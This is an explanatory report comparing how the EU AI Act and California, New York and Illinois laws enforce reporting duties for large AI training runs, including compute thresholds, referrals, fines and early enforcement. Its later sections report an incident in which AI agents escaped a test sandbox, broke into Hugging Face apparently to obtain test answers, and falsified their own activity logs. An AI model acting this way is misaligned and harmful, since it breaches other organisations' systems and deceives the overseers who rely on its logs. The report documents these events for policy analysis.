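# Enforcing reporting duties for large AI training runs when referrals lead to no action

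## What must be reported about large AI training runs, and what does a referral do?

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or trains an existing one further. The largest runs use tens of thousands of specialised chips for months. Several governments place legal duties on developers whose runs exceed a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold. These developers may have to tell a public authority about the model, publish their approach to risk, report accidents or answer questions. Proposed international agreements would put similar duties on states.

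Many of these arrangements split the work between two bodies. One receives the reports and notices breaches, and the other decides whether to act on them. In a referral, the first body formally passes a suspected or established breach to the second, which is often free to do nothing.

### How large is a training run?

Regulators measure the size of a training run by its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that the chips perform. The similar abbreviation FLOP/s refers to speed, in operations per second.

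A language model consists of a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training adjusts them while the model works through text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, explain the usual estimate. Passing one token through the model costs about 2 operations per parameter. Working back from the model's error to find out how each parameter should change costs about twice as much, so another 4. That gives 6 operations per parameter per token:

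training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This is more than three times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of California's 10^26. A developer that intends to offer this model in the EU must notify the Commission, but the model creates no duties under California's law. A model trained on the same amount of text would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach California's threshold.

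The formula is rough but good enough for most purposes. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the short formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation. Larger differences come from the choice of inputs. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count. A model with 1 trillion parameters that activates 100 billion per token would use 9 × 10^24 FLOP on the same 15 trillion tokens, which is below both thresholds.

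The laws also differ on which computation counts as part of a run. California includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The EU act's recitals also mention generating synthetic training data, which Erben and colleagues would prefer to exclude. These differences can determine whether a duty applies to a run near a threshold.

### Four duties that go by the name of reporting

The first duty is to notify an authority of a training run. Of the four laws compared here, only the EU's AI Act imposes it. Under *Article 52*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met". Because developers plan long training runs in advance, the second condition can move the notice to a date before training starts. The act doesn't specify when a provider counts as knowing.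 Erben and colleagues would set that moment at the point where the developer commits its computing resources, which they estimate happens a few days to four weeks before training.

California, New York and Illinois require no notice of a training run, although their laws use the start of training as a trigger. Under California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), a company becomes a "frontier developer" once it has begun to train a model above 10^26 FLOP, but it does not have to tell anyone that the run has begun or ended. The state learns of the model when the developer publishes a transparency report at release. It may learn something earlier from the quarterly summaries that large developers send of their risk assessments on internal use of such models.

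New York and Illinois also require a disclosure statement, though it is less like a notice of training runs than its name suggests. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the state's RAISE Act, requires the company's names, addresses, owners and contact persons, but not a list of models or runs. The bill lets the supervising office consider further reporting requirements by regulation, so New York could perhaps add a notice of training runs without a new statute. Executive Order 14110, since repealed, once imposed a federal reporting duty at this scale, and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces the 10^26 figure to it.

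Developers have a separate duty to publish and follow a safety framework, a standing document on how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The state laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Readers can learn a good deal about a company's methods from its framework, but not whether a particular run is under way.

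Developers file incident reports after something has gone wrong, and the definitions of an incident are narrow. Under SB 53, theft of a model's weights (its trained parameters) is a reportable incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they comply with the AI Act, is stricter. According to METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the loss of weights, within five days.

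Only the last of the four duties, answering an overseer's questions, lets an authority ask for information the developer has not volunteered. In the EU, every provider of a general-purpose model, even one below the threshold, must record the computation and time used in training and hand over that documentation on request. The three state acts contain no comparable duty. New York and Illinois require a named contact for inquiries, and Illinois also gives officials access to a redacted audit report. Any wider power to compel answers would have to come from other state law.

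| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Providers of general-purpose models; more duties above 10^25 FLOP | Developers above 10^26 FLOP; most duties only above $500m revenue | As California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As California |
| Notice of a training run | To the Commission, within two weeks | None | None | None |
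| Safety framework | To the AI Office, under the Code | On the developer's website | On the developer's website | On the developer's website, from 2028 |
| Incident report | To the AI Office, in 2 to 15 days by type of harm, under the Code | To the Office of Emergency Services, in 15 days | To an office in the Department of Financial Services, in 72 hours | To the emergency agency and the Attorney General, in 72 hours |
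| Answers to questions | To the AI Office, on request | No such duty in the act | Named contact only | Named contact; redacted audit report on request |
| Start | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

The AI Office in the table is the part of the Commission that supervises these providers. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours where an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Illinois act, which Governor Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the newest of the four. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* singles out its annual independent audits, which neither California nor New York requires. The auditors will check whether a developer followed its procedures, but they will not have to look for undeclared training runs.

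### From duty to sanction

A breach leads to a penalty only if every link in a chain holds:

duty → detection → finding → referral → decision → sanction

The chain can fail at the start because a run falls outside the definition, as the 3.6 × 10^25 run does in California. Detection fails when the developer doesn't report the run and nobody else can see it. Europe is badly placed to detect runs because about 75 percent of data centres are outside it, according to a figure cited by Erben and colleagues. A finding that a developer broke the rules requires more than a doubtful number. Developers can also estimate a run's compute from the chips and hours it used, and the results of the two methods can differ by a factor of two without anyone having lied. If a provider declares 8 × 10^24 FLOP and an official calculates 1.2 × 10^25, the official has reason to question the declared figure but no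 proof of a breach.

In California, the Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports it receives from developers, and it "may transmit" them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, and the act does not require the office to tell the Attorney General about a report that came late or never came. New York goes slightly further. Its office "shall consider" sending reports to the attorney general, who "may" then bring a case. This duty is weak, because the office can comply by considering a referral and sending nothing.

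Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the engrossed text of SB 315, removes this link for incidents by requiring developers to report to the emergency agency and the Attorney General at the same time. No official can then withhold a report from the Attorney General, who still has sole power to seek the main penalties and no obligation to use it. In the EU, the Commission can classify a model without an outside prosecutor. It receives the provider's notice, and it can also designate a model as posing systemic risk (the EU AI Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models) when the provider never sent one. The EU still has a kind of referral, in which an independent scientific panel sends the Commission a formal alert and the Commission "may" then designate the model.

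A referral passes information to a body with the power to act. It does not by itself stop a training run, fine anyone or oblige the developer to answer, so its practical value depends on what that body decides to do.

Enforcement can also fail at the last step, the penalty. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of the $500 million in annual revenue above which a developer counts as "large". New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations. All three acts require every developer above 10^26 FLOP to report critical incidents, but their penalty clauses apply only to large developers. A developer above the compute threshold with $400 million in revenue would therefore break the law by hiding an incident but face no fine under these acts.

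In New York and Illinois, the supervising agency can impose one penalty without going through the attorney general. After notice and a hearing, it can fine a developer $1,000 for each day the developer operates without a current disclosure statement. This is the easiest sanction to impose, but it applies to the document that contains the least information about training.

### Five forms of inaction

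Inaction here means that a referral produces no decision at all. A reasoned refusal to prosecute is a decision, and others can read it and criticise it. Silence can have quite different causes:

- Veto or deadlock: a permanent member of the UN Security Council blocks a resolution about a state that inspectors have referred, and the Council adopts nothing.
- Lawful discretion: New York's attorney general receives an incident report, may sue, and lets the matter rest.
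- Lack of power: California's Attorney General learns that a developer with $400 million in revenue concealed an incident, and SB 53 offers no penalty to seek.
- Repeal of the mandate: the reporting duty under Executive Order 14110 ended with the order, along with any prospect of enforcing it.
- Delay: the EU's duties bound providers from 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could enforce them only from 2 August 2026.

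These causes call for different remedies. A deadline for decisions helps against delay and may embarrass an official who uses discretion to avoid deciding. It doesn't help an authority that lacks the power to punish, and a divided council can let the deadline pass. Repeal is the hardest case to design for, because the procedure usually disappears with the mandate.

### Duties on companies and duties on states

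All four laws in the table bind companies, which operate under a state that can make them obey. Its courts can order payment, its officials can collect it, and it controls access to its market. New York's bill limits that access directly by forbidding a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. When such a duty goes unenforced, it is usually because officials chose not to enforce it, lacked the power to, or acted slowly, and the same state could correct any of these problems.

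Countries owe treaty duties to one another, and no higher authority can reliably enforce them. The Security Council can bind governments, but any of its five permanent members can veto its decisions, and those members include the United States and China, where the leading developers are. Domestic laws in New York and Illinois don't solve this problem, because they define the "person" who can be a frontier developer as nongovernmental, which excludes training runs by government laboratories, however large.

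In practice the two kinds of duty overlap. An agreement might require each member state to make its companies report their runs. If a company hides a run from its own government, that government can investigate and punish the company. If the government ordered the hidden run, or knew about it and kept quiet, the state itself has breached the agreement, and the other members can only protest, refer the matter to a common body or take measures of their own.

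## Can the European Commission act alone against a developer that does not report?

The European Commission can legally act alone. It receives the notices, investigates when one is missing, and can fine a developer or take its model off the EU market without passing the case to a prosecutor or another council. It has held these powers since 2 August 2026. By early December it had sent requests for information to more than 30 companies, but no fine or market restriction was publicly known.

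### When does a developer "know"?

The procedure starts with the developer's notice. The developer has two weeks to give it, and that period can start as soon as the developer knows that its model will cross the threshold. Erben and colleagues list six points in a project when the developer could first know this.

| Point in the project | Timing | What the developer knows | Drawback for a notice |
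|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Infrastructure planning | 3 to 12 months before training | Rough model size, most compute it could use | Very uncertain |
| 2. Design of the model | 1 to 3 months before | Rough parameter count, amount of data | Compute estimate still uncertain |
| 3. Small-scale experiments | 2 to 6 weeks before | Tested design and settings | Method may still change |
| 4. Commitment of resources | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration, reserved chips | Little time for the regulator to prepare |
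| 5. Start of training | Day 0 | First measurements | Developer has already committed large sums |
| 6. End of training | Typically 2 to 6 months later | Exact total | Too late for prevention |

They choose the fourth. By then the developer has finished its experiments and can estimate the total with confidence, but it has not yet spent most of the computation. (The table gives their detailed estimate of the timing; their summary allows up to four weeks before training.)

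The choice matters because it sets when the two-week notice period starts. Suppose a developer commits its chips one week before a 90-day run. Its notice is due no later than day 7 of training, which leaves the Commission 83 days before the run ends. If the developer could instead wait until it had crossed the threshold, and the run ended just above 10^25, the notice might arrive two weeks after training had finished.

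This approach assumes that a run has a clear beginning, but a developer that updates one model continuously never commits to a single run. Erben and colleagues suggest that the reporting period for such a developer should begin when it commits to a programme of training that it expects to cross the threshold within a set period. A developer also can't describe the dangers of a model that doesn't exist yet, so they recommend further submissions after training and again when the model is final. They suggest that the first notice include the number and type of chips, how heavily the developer expects to use them, the planned duration and the calculation behind the compute estimate. Their advice does not bind the Commission, and Article 52 requires only the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold.

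A developer can also argue in its notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission must reject arguments that lack substance. Because the act presumes that a model above the threshold has high-impact capabilities, the developer seems to gain nothing if the Commission is slow to answer, though it does gain from delay at most later stages.

### What the Commission can do when no notice comes

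The Commission can designate a model even if its developer reported nothing, and Article 52 doesn't restrict how the Commission learns of the model. It does not have to prove an exact FLOP count and can rely on other criteria instead. Its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) mentions the number of users, scalability and access to tools. These criteria are easier to apply to a model already in use than to one still in training.

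The scientific panel, a group of 60 experts, can send alerts under Article 90 and ask the Commission to demand information from a provider. The Commission doesn't have to agree. The AI Office assesses whether to issue the request, according to the panel's rules as reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 16 Processing the request for assistance*.

According to the European Commission's text, the formal investigation usually begins with a request for information under Article 91. The Commission can ask for the documentation that every provider must keep, or for any other information it needs to assess compliance. It must state the legal basis, the purpose and a deadline.

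If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office may evaluate the model under *Article 92*, also in the European Commission's text, after consulting the board of member states' representatives. It can bring in independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in which the European Commission sets out the procedure, a provider may have to give evaluators access to the model's weights and the servers that host it, grant them the same access as its own employees, and switch off logs that would let it watch the evaluation.

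*Article 93*, in the European Commission's text, allows the Commission to take corrective measures. It can request compliance with certain duties, require steps against a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The compliance power covers Articles 53 and 54, on documentation and authorised representatives, but not Article 52, which contains the duty to notify. The Commission therefore can't use that power to order a developer to send a missing notice, though it can designate the model and fine the developer for the breach.

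The ceiling for fines, under *Article 101* in the European Commission's text, is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a firm with a turnover of 20 billion euros:

maximum fine = 0.03 × €20,000,000,000 = €600,000,000

The 15 million euro figure sets the maximum fine only for firms with a turnover below 500 million euros. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and the fine must be proportionate, so the fine for a first missed notice would probably be far below the maximum.

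Before fining a provider, the Commission sends it preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to reply. If fined, the provider can ask the Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine, but the court can also increase it. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to act. Each investigative step, including a request for information, restarts the five-year period, but the total is normally limited to ten years.

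The implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings. To do this, the Commission must find an infringement on a first look, and there must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the act protects. A developer's failure to notify could count as the infringement, but the Commission would still have to show the urgent risk.

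### Where inaction can still enter

The Commission both collects the evidence and takes the decision, so nobody outside it can hold up a case by ignoring a referral. Another advantage, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), is that the Commission fines model providers directly, whereas 27 national systems enforce the EU's data protection law, and critics consider some of them under-resourced and inconsistent.

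This design shifts the risk of inaction to the Commission itself. The Commission "may" designate a model, request information, evaluate the model, restrict it and fine its developer, but the articles set no deadline for deciding whether to do any of this. It needs a formal decision to drop proceedings it has opened, but if it never opens any, it does not have to give anyone a decision. An outsider's remaining option would then be to sue the Commission for failing to act.

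The AI Office is also short of staff. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes a Commission official's figure of 145 employees, including 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team. Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding another 38 people, but Soares reports that those posts still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. The two existing teams have 72 people in total. The comparison is rough, because those teams may have other work and other teams may help, but it suggests that the office can pursue only a few difficult cases at once.

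The Commission also faces political pressure from the United States. When it announced a fine of 890 million euros against Google in July 2026, under a different digital law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had already urged Washington in January to respect the EU's digital rules (Euronews, *EU Commissioner Virkkunen urges US to respect EU digital rules*, 2026). Trump made his threat after the Google decision, so we can't tell from this case whether an earlier threat would have stopped the fine. A fine against a leading American AI developer would be a better test.

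The act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, even if it is established elsewhere, so the Commission can fine a company in California or Hangzhou. Collecting the fine is harder if the company has no assets in Europe. Restricting the model's access to the EU market is then the stronger threat, but it works only on a developer that wants European customers, and it can't recall weights people have already downloaded. A developer that uses a model only internally, outside the EU, may never place it on the EU market.

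According to PPC Land, the AI Office will not have its full powers over models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 until August 2027. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) therefore advises providers to work out which timetable applies to each model.

### The first four months of enforcement

The best-supported date for the Commission's first requests for information is 24 August 2026, given by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq, which publishes legal briefings, gives 29 August. That date can't be right, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had already been sent requests. The mistake probably comes from a LinkedIn post about the requests that Virkkunen published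 on the weekend of 29 and 30 August, which Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) quotes.

The Commission sent developers of the most advanced models requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) adds that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model. The Commission sent a second set of requests to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data, which had been required for a year.

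Some very small developers had published adequate summaries of their training data. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) assessed five published summaries in March. They passed four, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Swiss model Apertus, and failed the one for Microsoft's Phi. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summary in the required form. Blankvoort et al. suspect that the large firms were exploiting the year in which the Commission could not yet enforce the duty.

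Those three firms may not have received the August request about summaries. The Commission did not name the 30 recipients, and Mondaq describes them as companies that had neither published a summary nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Virkkunen also said the Commission had not questioned some developers of advanced models because it had been in close dialogue with them. A large developer may therefore have avoided a formal request by talking to the office, even if it still had to publish a summary.

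In September a Commission spokesman said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building secure test environments to examine such models itself. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that on 11 October the Commission was still reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese.

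Three days later Euronews named two recipients, OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays Euronews's account that AI agents from both companies had broken into other organisations' systems during tests in the summer, and that the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. The topics match those of the August security requests, so these were probably the same requests rather than a second round. Legal experts dispute whether the AI Act covers the incidents. One possible difficulty is that the act's rules depend on a model being placed on the market, and these agents were still in testing.

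None of the public accounts mentions a developer failing to give notice of a training run. Mätzler does write that the office expected providers to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk, so the question may have come up in the requests. But the Commission has not yet publicly used Article 52 against a developer that failed to report.

### Must a provider answer a "simple request"?

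Mätzler reports that the August letters were titled "Simple request for information", which could wrongly suggest that a reply was optional. Mondaq explains that the AI Act has a separate regime for certain AI systems, under Article 75, in which nobody has to answer a simple request and only those who reply with false or misleading information can be fined. Article 91, which governs requests to providers of general-purpose models, has no separate category of simple requests. The provider "shall supply the information requested", whatever the letter's title, and Article 101 lists failure to comply with a request as a ground for a fine in its own right. According to Agence Europe, Virkkunen had said before August that requests would "become mandatory" once the new powers applied.

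A provider might object that Article 91 requires the letter to warn only of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, not of fines for failing to answer. This defence looks weak given the plain words of Article 101, but no court will rule on it until the Commission fines a provider for not answering.

Nothing happens automatically when a provider misses the deadline for answering a Commission request. The Commission can extend the deadline, start a dialogue, move on to an evaluation or open proceedings for a fine. A failure to answer is easier to prove than a false compute figure, which involves a technical dispute about evidence. The Commission needs to show only that it sent a valid request, that the deadline passed and that the provider was at least negligent.

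The maximum fine is the same as for other breaches, 600 million euros in the example above. Christoph gives a lower cap of 1 percent of turnover for failing to supply information, but Article 101 contains no such cap. The article refers in passing to periodic penalty payments, although its list of powers includes only fines. A provider that stays silent therefore seems to risk a single large fine rather than a penalty that grows every day, and it is uncertain whether that is enough to deter a rich company.

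### Who can alert the AI Office?

A request for information is useful only if the Commission knows whom to ask. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes three channels that the AI Office opened for outside information when enforcement began.

| Channel | Who can use it | Who cannot | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints tool | Any person or organisation with a complaint about an AI system that the office supervises | Anyone complaining about a model provider's duties under Articles 53 to 55 | No |
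| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional link to a provider, such as engineers, contractors and compliance staff | Outsiders, such as a journalist or academic with no such link | Yes |
| Downstream channel | Companies that build an AI system on another firm's model | The general public, and firms that have not built on the model | No |

For an unreported training run, the whistleblower tool is the most useful of the three. An engineer can anonymously report through a secure inbox, follow the case and answer questions. Downstream companies are poorly placed to help because they can't build on a model that its developer hasn't released. Their channel also covers Articles 53 to 55 but not the notice under Article 52. Mondaq interprets the legal right behind that channel more broadly, as a right to complain about any infringement of the act.

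When a downstream company's complaint has led to proceedings, the Commission must hear the company's views before it closes the case. The implementing regulation gives whistleblowers no equivalent right. A researcher who works out from public data that a model must have exceeded the threshold has no dedicated channel for reporting this. She can write to the Commission, which may act on information from any source, but she has no right to be heard before it drops the matter.

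### Dialogue first, or early penalties?

The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue is not sufficient. This makes sense because developers understand their unreleased models better than any regulator, and a small office can learn more from cooperative engineers than from lawyers who contest every question. If a provider promises during dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding under Article 93. Christoph argues that this could produce results without years of litigation, but warns that vague promises would teach providers that the office is unwilling to confront them.

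Before enforcement began, researchers and civil-society groups wrote a letter urging the Commission to use its new powers firmly, arguing that the regime's credibility depends on penalties in suitable cases. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. She wanted the office to concentrate its few enforcement staff on the handful of companies that build the most capable models. By early November, three months into enforcement, there had been no public penalty.

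Experience with the EU's law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act, offers some support to both sides. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the duties taking effect in August 2023, and later against TikTok, Meta and others. According to Christoph, none of these early cases led to a fine in the first year, but platforms took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission investigating. If he is right, visible proceedings may matter more than fines at the start. Requests to unnamed companies send a weaker signal than visible proceedings do.

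The missing training-data summaries are the best evidence against relying on goodwill. Small teams published theirs while some of the richest developers did not, so cost can hardly explain the omissions. The omissions don't show that dialogue fails when the Commission can impose fines, because it had no power to do so until August 2026. But dialogue is impossible with a developer that never notifies the Commission and never answers it. An early fine for ignoring an Article 91 request would require no judgement about the model's dangers, and it would show other providers that they have to reply.

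## What happens in the United States when officials do not act on a report or complaint?

The United States once had a federal duty to report large training runs. President Biden created it in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. Companies that used more than 10^26 FLOP to train a model, or planned to, had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how they protected the model's weights and how the model performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23 FLOP.

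The order also covered hardware. Anyone who acquired or held a computing cluster with a theoretical top speed above 10^20 FLOP/s had to report its location and total computing power. If such a cluster ran at 40 percent of its top speed, it would reach the threshold for models in about a month:

10^26 FLOP ÷ (0.4 × 10^20 FLOP/s) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 29 days

The cluster reports therefore gave officials a second way to notice a large run, which could help when the company training the model did not own the chips.

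In January 2024 the White House said that the Commerce Department had begun compelling developers to submit reports, including safety test results. The government did not publish the reports or a list of the companies that sent them, so outsiders can't tell whether every developer reported or whether the department pursued any that didn't.

In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to make the reporting routine. Companies would have told it every quarter about large runs and clusters, including those planned for the next six months, and would have had 30 days to answer its follow-up questions. The department had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. A final rule would probably have stayed in force for a while after the order was revoked, because its legal force would have come from the Defense Production Act and an agency normally has to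 consult the public before withdrawing a rule.

Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* on 2 December 2026 that there was still no comprehensive federal law on AI. No other federal duty to report training runs is publicly known, so a developer can apparently begin a run of any size without telling a federal agency.

### Who can enforce the state laws?

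The state laws do not require notice of a training run either. In each state, only the attorney general can seek the main penalties, which are up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois. Developers in Illinois must send incident reports directly to the attorney general, but the agencies that receive them in California and New York do not have to pass them on. The New York and Illinois acts do not take effect until January 2027, so only California's has an enforcement record to examine.

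*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists four ways a large developer can incur California's penalty: failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false or misleading statement, failing to report an incident, or breaking its own safety framework. The size of the penalty depends on how severe the violation is.

The public learns little about what happens after a developer files a report. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that developers send incident reports to the state and do not have to publish them. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to produce an anonymised summary of incidents each year, but only from January 2027. Mission Local reported that, at a hearing in August 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the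 act, and that no company had reached the thresholds for an incident report when it passed. If the office has received no reports, nothing reportable may have happened, or developers may be hiding incidents.

According to Kodama and Chen, staff who assess or manage risk at a California developer can bypass the emergency office and take evidence of a breach straight to the Attorney General, and their employer may not retaliate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the company's investigation. The act does not require the Attorney General to give similar updates or to decide by a deadline whether to sue. An outside group that complains has no formal role, regardless of how a court might view the official's failure to respond.

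### The Midas Project's complaint

The first public accusation under SB 53 came from an outside group, after OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in early February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the company's first to reach the "high" category of cybersecurity risk in its Preparedness Framework, a document on managing dangerous capabilities. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the dispute that followed.

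OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so such a release would violate state law.

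OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only when high cybersecurity risk occurred together with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report published with the model. Its tests had found no long-range autonomy, and its internal experts agreed.

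The disagreement is about both the text and the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the relevant documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. OpenAI admits it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on substitutes. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

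This last argument seems right as a matter of good practice but may not be enough to win a penalty. SB 53 lets each developer write the framework it must then obey, and a vague framework is harder to enforce than a precise one. An attorney general would have to persuade a court that OpenAI's reading was wrong, or that the model had an ability which nobody knows how to measure well. If the attorney general won, the penalty would be at most $1 million per violation.

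The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. About a week later, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (Hu and Dastin, 2026) reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta's office was building a unit to oversee AI. State authorities had also told OpenAI that they had an "ongoing interest" in the safety of its products. Neither step had a stated connection to the Midas Project's complaint.

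By early December 2026 the office had announced no finding, penalty or closure. It may have decided that the wording was too ambiguous to support a case, it may still be investigating, or it may never have started. The Midas Project can't tell which, and neither can another developer that wants to know how strictly the state will read its framework.

### Why the Hugging Face intrusion was not reportable

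In July 2026 a much more serious event tested the same law. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step human direction, escaped from the test environment and reached the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own testing until days after Hugging Face had detected and stopped it.

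OpenAI itself disclosed the incident. At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The act covers incidents that kill or injure people or cause catastrophic harm, and nobody claimed that this one had. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the act was never meant to require a report for every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

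The act also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls, and here Snow's conclusion is easier to dispute. KQED reports that SB 53 excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Kodama and Chen describe a narrower exemption, for behaviour in tests designed to elicit deception. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, and according to METR, some of the agents falsified parts of their own activity logs. That looks like deception that the narrower exemption would not cover. But the act also requires that the behaviour show a materially greater catastrophic risk, so the office may still have been right. It had no power to fine OpenAI in any case, and no court has ruled on the question.

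State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. SB 1047 would also have required outside audits every year, whereas the outside investigators of this attack needed OpenAI's permission. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had detected irregular behaviour as early as May. They also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or its response.

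In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. One expert told Fortune (2026) that the request might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. Newsom later signed two bills on AI safeguards, but it isn't clear that either extends SB 53 in this way.

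### Which laws did the attorneys general use?

On 3 August, 15 state attorneys general led by Iowa's Brenna Bird wrote to OpenAI that it might have broken state and federal law, "including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes" (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They told the company to preserve its records on the intrusion and any similar incidents, and to protect employees who reported wrongdoing. They also asked it to stop testing its models' ability to carry out advanced attacks until it could show that the testing was safe.

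California did not sign the letter, which does not mention the state's SB 53. The 15 states that signed could not have enforced that act, and none had a similar law. The letter set no penalty, though it warned that a court could punish OpenAI for destroying evidence. The letter's future depends partly on new officials. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won the attorney general's office in Iowa, Kansas and Texas in November. All three states had signed the letter under Republicans.

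Bonta announced a formal investigation in early September. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start" (Politico, cited in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The office had therefore been working on the incident for weeks before the announcement, which is a good reason not to read much into its silence about the Midas Project. Bonta said he was watching the industry on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights law. He already had some leverage over OpenAI, because he had approved its corporate restructuring the year before on condition that it made binding security commitments.

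At the end of September, Attorney General Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a formal demand for information. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes it as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at the company. SB 53 gives officials no general right to question a developer, so the power to issue the subpoena had to come from older law.

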